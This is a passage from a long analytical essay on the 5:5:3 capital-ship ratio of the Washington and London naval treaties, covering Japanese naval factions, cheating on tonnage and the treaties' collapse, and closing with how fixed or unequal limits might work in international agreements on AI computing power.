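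His case therefore rested on the value of limiting the American fleet. A committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō, who had been his aide in Washington, restated it in 1928. The committee argued that because Japan was so much weaker than Britain and the United States, it was "to our advantage to keep them tied down" at 10:10:6, even though Japan's share was smaller.

Katō Kanji and Katō Tomosaburō may have disagreed less than their later reputations suggest. Asada describes a fierce struggle that ended with Katō Kanji in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now", though his source for the outburst is a book published in 1968. The historian Ian Gow argues instead that Katō Kanji pressed for 70 per cent because Katō Tomosaburō wanted him to, and that he later praised the treaty in public while disliking it in private.

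Gow's account fits the minutes of 2 December, in which Katō Tomosaburō told Hughes and Balfour that he personally still believed in 70 per cent. It is harder to reconcile with the secret telegram to the General Staff. Perhaps the two worked together until the minister decided to give way, and fell out afterwards.

### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

The quarrel between Katō Tomosaburō and Katō Kanji continued after the conference because each had followers in a different part of the navy. Officers who had helped Katō Tomosaburō in Washington, among them Hori Teikichi and Yamanashi Katsunoshin, held posts in the Navy Ministry, which dealt with budgets and the cabinet. Historians call them the Treaty Faction. Katō Kanji's supporters, who became known as the Fleet Faction, were strongest in the Naval General Staff and among officers at sea. His closest ally, Suetsugu Nobumasa, ran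 the General Staff's operations section.

Neither group had a formal membership, and the two did not divide exactly by office. For example, Ōsumi Mineo, an ally of Katō Kanji, was vice-minister in the Navy Ministry from 1925 to 1928. But different careers encouraged different views. By 1930 the leading Treaty Faction officers had long administrative experience but little experience in important fleet commands, while Katō Kanji and Suetsugu had never held a major post in the ministry.

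Katō Tomosaburō saw the danger, and in Washington he had considered opening the post of navy minister to civilians and placing the General Staff firmly under the minister. He became prime minister in June 1922 but was already seriously ill, and he died in August 1923 without carrying out either reform. Katō Kanji, by then vice-chief of the General Staff, moved faster. In February 1923 the army and navy staffs completed a new national defence policy, and they consulted the prime minister only after they had agreed on it.

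The policy named the United States as the chief hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy and predicted that a clash would come "sooner or later". Its reasons included American economic ambitions in China and prejudice against Japanese immigrants. It came a year before the Immigration Act and only a year after Japan had signed a treaty meant to make such a war less likely.

The Treaty Faction still held to some of the navy's old demands. Nomura's committee judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" and thought war with the United States unlikely, while a dissenting opinion attached to its report predicted war over the China market. But both the majority and the dissenters insisted on 70 per cent for auxiliary ships. The majority regarded 60 per cent in battleships as a one-time concession, made in return for the freeze on fortifications, and saw no reason to repeat it.

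The London treaty of 1930 brought the split into the open. The Treaty Faction won the argument over signing it but lost control of the navy soon afterwards. After the murder of Inukai in May 1932, Takahashi Sankichi, the vice-chief of the General Staff and a confidant of Katō Kanji, won more power for his office by arguing that the navy had to placate its angry young officers. In 1933 and 1934, Navy Minister Ōsumi forced Yamanashi, Hori, Sakonji Seizō and other supporters of the treaties into retirement. This left few senior officers who could make Katō Tomosaburō's case from inside the navy.

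### How angry was the public?

The public seems to have cared much less than the navy, at least at first. A Reuter report from Tokyo, printed in Papers Past on 1 December 1921, described newspapers full of the 70 per cent demand and a public that "declines to become aroused". People were more interested in saving money than in the details of naval limits. In the *Asahi* newspaper, a General Kōno urged the army to offer cuts before the conference could ask for them. According to the report, many other articles were equally frank.

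In Washington, Prince Tokugawa, another Japanese delegate, told reporters that the experts who wanted 70 per cent did not speak for the delegation. Kawakami interviewed Japanese officials and naval men on the afternoon of Hughes's speech and found them calm. One man who knew naval affairs well told him the plan went only "a little further than we had expected". Kawakami was writing for American newspapers and wanted to reassure their readers, so he may have made the mood sound friendlier than it was.

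Japan's acceptance of the ratio provoked a sharper response. In Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, from 20 December, Katō Tomosaburō predicted that Japan "as a whole, will rejoice" and that only a few unimportant quarters would object. The same column reported that police in Tokyo had broken up a demonstration outside the American embassy, where protesters had handed out pamphlets entitled "Punish America". The *Asahi*, which had published Kōno's appeal three weeks earlier, attacked the delegates for giving up the 70 per cent ratio. Several papers angrily objected that the Americans would keep additional battleships in exchange for Japan keeping the *Mutsu*.

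These reports show that some people were angry, but not how many. Katō Kanji is a useful witness on this question. He complained for years that the lack of public support at home had handicapped him in Washington, even though he had good reason to claim that the nation had been behind him.

The government was pleased with the savings. Prime Minister Takahashi told the Diet that because of the conference "we can reduce military expenditures and have a little surplus", as quoted in The National Interest. Armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of government spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930, according to Oh. As late as June 1930, a crowd at Tokyo station cheered the delegates who had returned from London with another unequal naval treaty.

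### Cause or slogan?

The ratio may have created the resentment, or it may have given a slogan to officers who would have opposed any limit. Asada gives most weight to the navy's own history. He used to regard Katō Tomosaburō as the guardian of naval orthodoxy, but now points out that Katō Tomosaburō abandoned the navy's established doctrine, which allowed Katō Kanji and his followers to present themselves as its true heirs. The settlement depended on Katō Tomosaburō's authority and never won lasting support among the officers who had to live with it. Saitō Makoto, an admiral who was prime minister in 1933, similarly traced the navy's troubles at the time to Katō Kanji's hostility to the policy of 1921.

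Some political scientists give more weight to status. Steven Ward argues that Japan turned against the international order when its people concluded that racial prejudice would always keep them out of the top rank. Rohan Mukherjee emphasizes how openly and fairly the naval conferences treated Japan. Oh objects that the timing of the worst humiliations fits neither theory. Japan accepted the ratio two years after the racial equality clause was defeated, and stayed in the treaty for a decade after the Immigration Act. He argues that most civilian and military leaders still thought good standing abroad and sound finances were worth a smaller navy, until the depression of 1930–31 discredited those leaders and all their policies.

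Oh's account of the timing is persuasive, but "consensus" is too strong a word. In 1923 the navy adopted a policy that predicted war with America, and it never stopped asking for a 70 per cent ratio. Oh explains why the resentment became government policy in the 1930s better than he explains why so many officers felt it in the 1920s.

Publicity helped to spread resentment of the ratio. *Return to great power competition*, a chapter on the navy's public relations, finds that journalists and commentators with good naval connections argued the two factions' cases after 1922. The navy lost control of this debate after the London conference and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931. In mid-1933 it began a campaign in its own name. The public hostility that diplomats reported in 1934 was therefore partly the result of persuasion.

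The Fleet Faction's demands also grew. The navy's mid-1920s study proposed asking for equality at the next conference and settling for 80 per cent, though the navy decided to keep to 70. By the end of the decade Katō Kanji thought even 70 was insufficient. Conceding 70 per cent in 1921 would probably not have satisfied him for long, but it might have left him with fewer followers, because many officers who did not object to a treaty in itself believed 60 per cent was dangerous. The ratio gave officers with different worries a single number to blame, though it did not create the faction's ideas about America.

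By 1934 Japan's objection had grown from the size of the ratio to the use of ratios at all. In 1933 Ōsumi had told an American news agency that Japan would demand a change in the ratios. Grew, the American ambassador, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* that Foreign Minister Hirota Kōki addressed the Diet on the subject at the end of January 1934. Hirota said that the government had not yet settled its policy for the next naval conference, but he doubted "whether it is rational to limit naval strength by ratios", and whether an agreement based on them would contribute to world peace.

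## How long did the ratio hold, and why did it end?

The limits on capital ships lasted their full term, from August 1923 to 31 December 1936. The three largest navies added only the few battleships the treaty allowed and disposed of those it required them to give up. They competed instead in cruisers and other auxiliary ships until a second treaty limited those too, in 1930. Japan accepted the unequal limits in that treaty, but in 1934 it refused any ratio.

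### The battle fleets

The United States finished the *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, and Britain built the *Nelson* and *Rodney*. At the start of 1930, the American, British and Japanese fleets had 18, 20 and 10 capital ships, as the Washington treaty had planned. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 reduced them further. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, names nine ships for disposal: three American, five British and one Japanese. Each country could keep one of its ships, partly disarmed, for training. The three powers could have started replacing old battleships in 1931, but they agreed to wait until after 1936.

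| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, start of 1930 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 56% |
| Their tonnage | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 57% |
| Ships after the London cuts | 15 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Their tonnage | 456,200 | 430,450 | 273,820 | 60% |

These tonnages come from the 1922 lists, so they exclude any weight that navies added when they modernised their ships. They include the two new British battleships at the permitted maximum of 35,000 tons each.

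The London cuts produced an exact 5:5:3 ratio in numbers of ships, which Salmond had not expected to happen before 1942. Japan's tonnage rose from 57 to 60 per cent of the American total, although Japan had built no battleships since the *Mutsu*. The American fleet went from 6 per cent smaller than the British by tonnage to 6 per cent larger.

Governments found these limits easy to keep because the limits saved money and nobody could have built a battleship in secret. But the long pause left all three navies with ageing fleets. The historian Thomas Buckley points out in Goldstein and Maurer that many of the ships would be twenty years old by 1936, the age at which the treaty allowed replacement. The limits on rebuilding added to the problem. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* notes that navies had been used to updating their major warships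 constantly.

### The race in cruisers

The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the normal one, because a smaller cruiser might have to fight a rival's larger one.

In 1929 the Japanese ambassador described his country's cruiser programme to Henry Stimson, the U.S. Secretary of State, who recorded the talk in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*. Japan had four large cruisers in service and four under construction, plus four 7,100-ton cruisers that also carried 8-inch guns. It hoped eventually to have 126,000 tons of large cruisers, 70 per cent of an American total of 180,000.

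| Cruisers with 8-inch guns | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built or under construction, about the end of 1929 | 8 | 15 | 12 |
| Maximum under the London treaty | 18 | 15 | 12 |

The United States also had ten lighter cruisers of the *Omaha* class, left over from the 1916 programme. According to Buckley, American statesmen thought it unfair and unsporting of the others to build so many cruisers, although it was legal. Hughes had proposed 5:5:3 for auxiliary ships too, and Americans tended to remember his proposal as an understanding. Shidehara, by now foreign minister, told Stimson through the ambassador that Katō Tomosaburō had expressed only general agreement in 1921 and had accepted nothing about auxiliary ships.

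In 1921 Hughes had called existing strength the only fair basis for a ratio. The same rule would have given Japan three heavy cruisers for every two American ones in 1929. The American government now wanted a 5:3 ratio in cruisers, even though that ratio no longer matched the fleets.

President Calvin Coolidge tried to extend the ratio to auxiliary ships at a conference in Geneva in the summer of 1927. France and Italy declined to attend. The American delegates proposed up to 300,000 tons of cruisers each for the United States and Britain and 180,000 for Japan, and they wanted 25 ships of the largest type. The British said they needed about 70 cruisers, totalling 560,000 tons, to protect the empire's trade routes, though many could be smaller ships. Britain would accept equality with the United States, but only at a level that suited its own needs. The Americans had called the conference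 to save money, but to match Britain they would have had to build almost twice the tonnage they had proposed.

The Japanese delegates hoped to avoid another 60 per cent ratio, but the British and Americans never agreed on a figure to which a ratio could be applied. The conference broke up on 4 August without a treaty. Buckley blames the American decision to leave the talks to naval experts, who treated the ratio as a technical matter. Naval officers probably made compromise harder, but the gap of 260,000 tons would have troubled diplomats as well. In 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more heavy cruisers, largely out of anger at the failure in Geneva.

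### The London treaty of 1930

Stimson hoped to avoid a public quarrel at the next conference, which opened in London in January 1930. Publicity had helped Hughes in 1921, but by 1930 each side had a number to defend. Stimson had told the Japanese ambassador that nobody should announce detailed figures in the opening speeches, because newspapers in each country would "dig in" and make compromise harder.

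Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet adopted three goals on 26 November 1929, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in auxiliary ships as a whole, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Japanese admirals cared most about heavy cruisers, which they considered almost capital ships and hoped would make up for some of Japan's shortage of battleships.

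The British and Americans settled their own dispute in the first weeks, but the Americans and Japanese reached deadlock. On 8 February Hori Teikichi of the Navy Ministry cabled the Japanese naval delegates that ignoring Japan's demands "must be considered an insult". If this continued, he wrote, they should steer the talks towards failure. British codebreakers intercepted the telegram, and Webster prints it in *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*. Hori was a leading member of the Treaty Faction. Commenting on the telegram in the same work, Peter Mauch infers that even the officers who favoured a treaty needed American concessions before they could overrule those who did not.

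Robert Craigie, the chief British negotiator, found the solution. According to a commentary by Ferris that Webster also prints, Craigie devised a formula that would delay some of the American heavy cruisers, and secretly suggested that the Japanese fall back on it if their talks with the Americans stalled. Decrypted telegrams had shown him that Tokyo wanted a deal. Hori's telegram cannot have influenced him, because the codebreakers took five weeks to read it. By then the American senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, had reached a compromise.

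The treaty set these limits for the end of 1936, in tons:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
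| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan's total was about 1,300 tons short of 70 per cent, less than the weight of a large destroyer. In heavy cruisers it had formally accepted 60 per cent, but the United States promised to finish only fifteen of its eighteen ships by 1935 and to complete the last three no faster than one a year. If each American ship displaced 10,000 tons, Japan's share would fall gradually:

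| End of year | American heavy cruisers allowed in service | Japan's tonnage as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 72% |
| 1936 | 16 | 68% |
| 1937 | 17 | 64% |
| 1938 | 18 | 60% |

The treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so Japan would not face the full 60 per cent limit unless a later agreement kept the ratio. The American delegates could tell the Senate that they had held to 5:3, while the Japanese delegates could tell Tokyo that they had roughly 70 per cent for as long as the treaty lasted.

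Equality in submarines was less favourable to Japan than it looks, because the limit was almost a third below the 78,000 tons Japan wanted. The ambassador had told Stimson in 1929 that Japan would not insist on parity in submarines and did not mind if the Americans had more. The Japanese navy wanted a certain number of boats to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and a lower limit on American submarines did not make up for having fewer of its own.

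France and Italy refused limits on their auxiliary ships, so the treaty, at Britain's insistence, let any of the other three powers exceed its limits if new building by an outside power threatened its security. The remaining two could then add ships in proportion.

In the US Senate, critics complained that the British had outwitted the American negotiators again. Senator Kenneth McKellar ranked Britain's success at Washington above the defeat of the Spanish Armada. Buckley puts the cost of reaching the American limits at over a billion dollars, which Congress had shown little willingness to pay and few senators wanted to discuss.

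### The crisis in Tokyo

Hamaguchi's cabinet accepted the compromise on 1 April 1930, over the objections of the Naval General Staff. Katō Kanji, now its chief, had tried to appeal to the emperor to stop the treaty. The dispute then shifted from how large the fleet should be to who had the right to decide its size.

Japan's constitution of 1889 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy in one article and the power to set their peacetime strength in another. On matters of command, the chiefs of staff advised him without going through the cabinet. Hamaguchi's government argued that the navy's strength was a question of budgets and foreign relations, on which the cabinet advised. The General Staff answered that it could not be responsible for defending the country with a fleet it considered too small. Its supporters accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's supreme command.

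The constitution was unclear on this, because it named the emperor's powers without specifying which advisers controlled each one. The General Staff was in effect claiming a veto, because if the cabinet needed the Staff's consent to set the size of the fleet, no elected government could sign a naval treaty that the admirals opposed.

According to the National Diet Library, the opposition Seiyūkai party took up the accusation in the Diet, and right-wing groups did so outside it. This was short-sighted, because the Seiyūkai hoped to lead a cabinet itself. Hamaguchi had the support of the public and of Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne. He overcame the opposition in the Diet, pressed the Privy Council to accept the treaty, and secured ratification on 2 October 1930.

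On 14 November a young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. Hamaguchi never recovered and died in August 1931. The following month, Japanese army officers in Manchuria began seizing the region without their government's approval.

### Checking the limits without inspectors

The limits survived this crisis, and governments continued to monitor each other without inspections. The London treaty expanded the reporting requirement for new ships to cover most smaller warships. Each power had to give the details within a month of laying the keel and again within a month of completion. Naval attachés, published budgets and photographs helped foreign navies check these reports.

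This was enough to count ships but not to work out their displacement, which depends on a hull's length, beam (width) and draught (depth under water). Observers can measure length and beam from photographs, but draught varies with the load and is harder to judge.

Japan's reports of its ships' sizes could be very misleading. According to Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser*, Japan reported the standard displacement of these cruisers as 8,500 tons when it was about 11,000. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's recognition sheet *Mogami Class* (1942) lists a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A solid block of that size would displace about 15,900 tons. Because a cruiser's hull tapers, it might fill 54 per cent of the block and displace roughly 8,500 tons, which matches the official figure. But Wikipedia gives the draught as 18 feet 1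 inch, and a hull of the same shape with that draught would displace about 10,400 tons. Understating the draught by a little over three feet was enough to hide most of the excess.

The American sheet also gives an estimate of 14,000 tons, which shows that the US Navy no longer believed the official figure but did not know the true one. By 1942 the ships had larger guns and weighed more than when they were new.

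Other navies exceeded the limits too. All the actual tonnages below are approximate.

| Ships | Reported or permitted, tons | Actual, tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: *Mogami*-class cruisers | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| Italy: *Zara*-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| Italy: *Littorio*-class battleships, begun in 1934 | 35,000 | over 40,000 | over 14% |
| United States: carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |

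The United States relied on a loose interpretation of the Washington treaty, applying the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting existing ships to the two carriers while it was still converting them.

Governments also used gaps in the rules. The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so several navies designed torpedo boats to fit the exemption.

Buckley dates most of the serious violations to the 1930s, when trust between the powers was already failing. The violations gave the countries that committed them some advantage but did not change the balance of power. Japan hid about 10,000 tons across the four *Mogami* cruisers, equal to one heavy cruiser or a tenth of its allowance for light cruisers. It gained more by reversing its concessions after the treaties ended. It replaced the *Mogamis*' 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which increased its heavy cruisers from twelve to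 sixteen, and rebuilt its training ship, the *Hiei*, as a battleship.

### The common upper limit

The London treaty required a new conference in 1935, and the powers began preliminary talks in London in October 1934. Japan's delegates, led by Matsudaira and Rear-Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, first met the Americans on 24 October. The World War II Multimedia Database summarises their main demand as a "common upper [tonnage] limit" for the war fleets of all the treaty powers. Each government could then decide how close to that limit to build.

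Japan also proposed large reductions. Papers Past's *Japan to Act* reports that Saito Hirosi, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, said his country would discard half its navy if the United States and Britain accepted the same maximum. The other two would have lost much more than Japan. If the ceiling for capital ships had been half of Japan's 315,000 tons, the United States and Britain would each have had to cut from 525,000 tons to 157,500, a reduction of 70 per cent. If the ceiling had stayed at 525,000, Japan could have increased its tonnage by two-thirds.

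Japan also wanted to abolish or severely restrict "aggressive" ships, but according to Papers Past's *Naval Talks in London*, it was difficult to decide which types were offensive. An aircraft carrier could threaten a distant coast or defend its own. The same press report says that the American delegate, Norman Davis, refused Japan's claim to equality.

Secretary of State Cordell Hull explained the American refusal in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (Hull, 1934). He accepted that every nation should have equal security but denied that this meant equal armaments, since countries had different defensive needs. The two governments had largely exchanged positions since 1921, when the Japanese navy used much the same reasoning to ask for 70 per cent and Hughes dismissed arguments from national need.

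The Japanese navy's own planning makes it hard to accept that Japan needed parity for defence. By its officers' three-to-two rule, Japan could defend itself with a fleet about 67 per cent the size of the American one, and in auxiliary ships it already had more than that. An equal Japanese fleet, concentrated in one ocean, would have dominated the western Pacific. Grew noticed that the Japanese press and navy insisted that Japan could not defend its shores without parity, even as newspapers and speakers boasted that the navy could already beat the Americans easily.

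Honour also mattered to Japan. Matsudaira told the British that Japan would not be satisfied with "shadow without substance", according to a conversation recorded by the U.S. State Department. In a speech that November, reported in Papers Past's *No Ratios*, Saito called the ratio system inappropriate and asked for parity instead. A compromise at 70 or 80 per cent could no longer meet this demand, because it would still be a ratio.

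### Notice and expiry

Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, in the text printed by Foreign Relations of the United States, set out how the agreement could end:

- The treaty would remain in force until at least 31 December 1936.
- If no power had given notice by 31 December 1934, it would continue until two years after one did.
- Notice by any one power would end the treaty for all five.
- The power giving notice had to write to the American government, which would inform the others. The notice took effect on the day Washington received it.
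- All five had to meet in conference within a year of that day.

A government could terminate the treaty without giving a reason or showing that another power had broken it. Under Article XXI, a power that thought changed circumstances had affected its security could instead call a conference to amend the treaty. Any amendment needed the agreement of the other powers, so either Washington or London alone could have blocked parity for Japan.

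The two-year delay protected the other powers against a surprise. A battleship took years to build, and the delay gave them time to authorise new ships before the limits ended. It also gave diplomats a chance to negotiate a replacement treaty.

Japan first asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed, as Ambassador Saito complained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. He therefore delivered notice on behalf of Japan alone on 29 December 1934, two days before the first deadline. The formal notice, reprinted in the German treaty record *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cites Article XXIII and gives no reason. Saito said in an accompanying note that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and had no intention of enlarging its navy aggressively. Neither he nor Secretary of State Hull accused the other side of cheating.

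The Japanese navy did not share the diplomats' regret. According to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934), senior officers had "joyfully" sent the news of the decision by wireless to squadron commanders and naval bases.

The conference that Article XXIII required opened in London on 9 December 1935. Britain proposed to drop the ratios and limit only the size and guns of each type of ship. The United States still opposed parity for Japan, and Japan walked out in January. In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns but set no total for any fleet. The signatories could raise the limits if other countries ignored them.

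The freeze on Pacific fortifications lapsed with the Washington treaty. Davis opposed keeping it as a separate agreement because, according to Pell, he thought it "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had already broken in several places. On 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired, British yards laid the keels of two battleships. That November Japan began building the *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

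### Why did it end?

New technology is a better explanation for the change in what navies built than for Japan's withdrawal. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May cites political scientist Hedley Bull's argument that limits on big-gun ships encouraged work on carriers and submarines. But the Washington treaty already limited carriers, and its Article XXI required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. The London treaty added limits on submarines. Japan's complaint in 1934 was about its share, and better aircraft would not have resolved it.

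American weakness at sea probably had more influence. Grew, writing from Tokyo on 27 December 1934, believed Japan had based its naval policy on the premise that the United States would never build up to its treaty limits. He blamed this on the two previous administrations, the apparent strength of American pacifists, and the Depression. Ferris, in his commentary in Webster, estimates that underfunding had reduced the real ratio of Britain, the United States and Japan to almost 5:4.5:3 by 1930. On that estimate, Japan's navy was already about 67 per cent as strong as the American one.

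Grew called part of his analysis guesswork, but the Fleet Faction had reasoned the same way. Mauch reports that in 1930 its officers expected to reach 70 per cent through competition if the London talks failed, which makes sense only if they thought the Americans would build slowly. By March 1934, however, Congress had authorised construction up to the treaty limits, and Japan still gave notice nine months later. The new programme may have made the treaty less attractive to Japan. While the United States stayed below its ceiling, Japan had more than 60 per cent of American strength, but its share would fall to the agreed 60 per cent once the Americans built up to their limit.

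The Depression helped to produce the London treaty, because governments with falling revenues were glad to postpone new battleships. But it also weakened Katō Tomosaburō's argument that Japan needed American loans, because American lending dried up after 1929. May compares the American economy to a "great storage battery" on which all the international settlements of the 1920s depended.

On finances alone, Japan would have stayed in the treaty. Grew reported that the army and navy took about 47 per cent of the 1935–36 budget and that the national debt nearly equalled a year's national income. He concluded that Japan would "under no circumstances invite a race in naval armaments" and would look for a compromise once the Americans had completed their programme. His figures gave him good grounds for this conclusion, but it was wrong. Hamaguchi or Katō Tomosaburō would probably have concluded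 the same from those figures, but by then men who shared their views had little control over naval policy.

Buckley also blames American diplomacy. Hughes had tied the ratio to agreements on the Pacific and China, but his successors tried to extend it without renewing those agreements. Senator Reed was proud of this: "We did not want any political arrangement whatsoever in the treaty." Buckley is right that the ratio became something of a fetish in Washington. But it is hard to see what another agreement on China would have achieved, since Japan had promised in 1922 to respect Chinese territory and its army took Manchuria anyway.

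The seizure of Manchuria fits the timing better than the other explanations. In 1930 a Japanese cabinet could still impose an unequal treaty on its admirals, and by 1934 it could not, although the ratio had not become worse. In between, army officers had defied the government and become popular for it. Grew's Dutch colleague, General Pabst, thought the navy wanted to match the army's deeds "in order not to lose caste with the public". A minister who defended the ratio also had reason to fear for his life. Naval officers had murdered a prime minister since the 1930 treaty, and in November 1934 Grew heard reports of two more plots against the government, which he could not confirm.

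Manchuria also changed the fleet's purpose. Japan was now breaking a treaty that Britain and the United States had signed, and both countries still claimed rights in China. A navy that could defend the home islands might not be able to keep Britain and the United States from interfering in China. Grew thought some in the Japanese army and navy eventually wanted to take control of China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies, one step at a time.

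The ratio had caused resentment in Japan since 1921, and it gave the Japanese navy a popular cause. But a slightly higher figure would probably not have saved the treaty, since Japan had obtained almost 70 per cent in auxiliary ships and then asked for equality. The limits depended on Japanese governments that valued good relations with Britain and the United States and could make the navy obey. Prompt American building might have strengthened those governments' argument in the 1920s by showing what Japan would face without a treaty, but by 1934 it came too late to help them.

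## What would a fixed, unequal limit look like in an AI agreement?

The Washington treaty capped the size of any new battleship, largely froze each fleet at a list of named ships, and set a ratio for the fleets that would replace them. Governments could copy any of these limits in an AI agreement, with computing power, or compute, in place of ships. Their choice of limit would largely decide which country gained.

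### Three designs and who gains from them

A uniform threshold sets the same limit for everyone. Proposals usually limit the arithmetic used in training, when a developer adjusts an AI model's internal values using large amounts of data, and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP). A freeze would hold each country to the AI chips it had on a given date. A national compute ratio would let countries add chips as long as their totals stayed within a fixed proportion.

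Suppose country A has 10 million AI chips and country B has 1 million of the same quality, which is close to some estimates for the United States and China. Without an agreement, A will have 40 million in two years. B, which starts with a tenth as many chips as A, might then have 8 million, a fifth of A's total, or 2 million, a twentieth.

| Situation in two years | A's chips, millions | B's chips, millions | A's lead in chips | Largest training run |
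|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, B gaining | 40 | 8 | 5 to 1 | A's can be larger |
| No agreement, B losing ground | 40 | 2 | 20 to 1 | A's can be larger |
| Uniform threshold | 40 | 8 or 2 | 5 or 20 to 1 | Equal |
| Freeze | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | A's can be larger |
| Ratio of 10 to 1 | 40 | 4 or 2 | 10 or 20 to 1 | A's can be larger |

A uniform threshold restricts A more than B. A common proposal would cap each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, could finish a run of that size in about a day and a half. B could therefore train models up to the limit with a small fraction of its chips, and A could no longer use its millions of extra chips to train a bigger model. A would keep its advantage in running finished models (inference), because it could run many more copies at once.

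A freeze helps whichever country would otherwise have lost ground. A freeze at 1 to 10 leaves B better off than if the ratio had moved to 2 to 40, but worse off than if it had moved to 8 to 40. It was hard to say who won in 1922 because nobody knew how many ships Congress would have paid to finish without the treaty.

In this example, a ratio of 10 to 1 suits A best. If B was gaining, it would have to give up half of its 8 million chips. Permission to own 4 million would be no use to B if it was losing ground, because it could obtain only 2 million. A would give up nothing in either case. The ratio also would not stop the race unless the agreement capped the total. The naval powers avoided this problem by writing fixed tonnage limits into their treaty, and the ratio followed from those limits.

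### What published proposals choose

Almost all detailed proposals set the same threshold for every country. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft, would have banned every country from developing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required regulation above 10²¹. The parties would have met at least once a year to review the threshold, since better methods would make dangerous systems possible with less computing.

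The most detailed recent draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

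The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues cites the Washington treaty twice. The first citation is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, with a footnote on the treaty's table naming the ships to be scrapped. The second is a precedent for declaring what one owns, because the powers exchanged inventories of their capital ships. The agreement would treat the United States and China as equals instead of borrowing the 5:5:3 ratio. Both would have the same training limits and a veto, and Scher and colleagues accept that this "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Other countries would start without a veto, so the inequality is between the two leading powers and everyone else.

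*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier treaty proposals, describes the same pattern of one training threshold with regulation above it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) likewise assumes a single ceiling on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals. Two include caps on chip production, but the comparison has no category for national shares. There is no known published proposal for an agreement between governments that divides compute among countries by fixed shares.

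The likely reason is that these writers have a different aim from Hughes. He wanted to stop a race for relative strength, so a fixed ratio between fleets made sense. A ratio does little to reassure someone who fears that a single AI system could cause a catastrophe, because a country could keep to its share and still build that system.

Unequal allowances appear in other settings. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes giving companies free allowances for the computing they use to run models, with more for a company like OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, than for a small one. The American government has also set limits by country without negotiating them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips, almost completely barred countries under arms embargoes, and capped imports by everyone else.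 The capped group included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). Some allies objected strongly to being in it.

The closest thing to 5:5:3 is a proposal for American export policy. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) propose that the United States sell China only as many chips as would keep the American lead in total compute at about 8 or 9 to 1. They put the current lead at between 9 and 12 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), would stop sales whenever the lead fell below 10 to 1. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, his committee called for American "superiority" in AI hardware, software and models (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). China would have no part in setting either ratio, and neither ratio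 would limit what the United States could build.

A ratio of new sales can also differ greatly from a ratio of totals. In January 2026 the American government allowed Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200 chips as Nvidia sells in the United States. If A in the example above bought 2 million more chips and B bought 1 million, A's lead would fall from 10:1 to 6:1.

### What could serve as the ton?

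Five units could do a similar job for AI to the one tonnage did for navies. Each has its own faults, but tonnage was a rough measure too. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary that opposes any binding agreement, argues that "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain." It points out that the number of parameters (internal values) in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, but the serious proposals do not count parameters.

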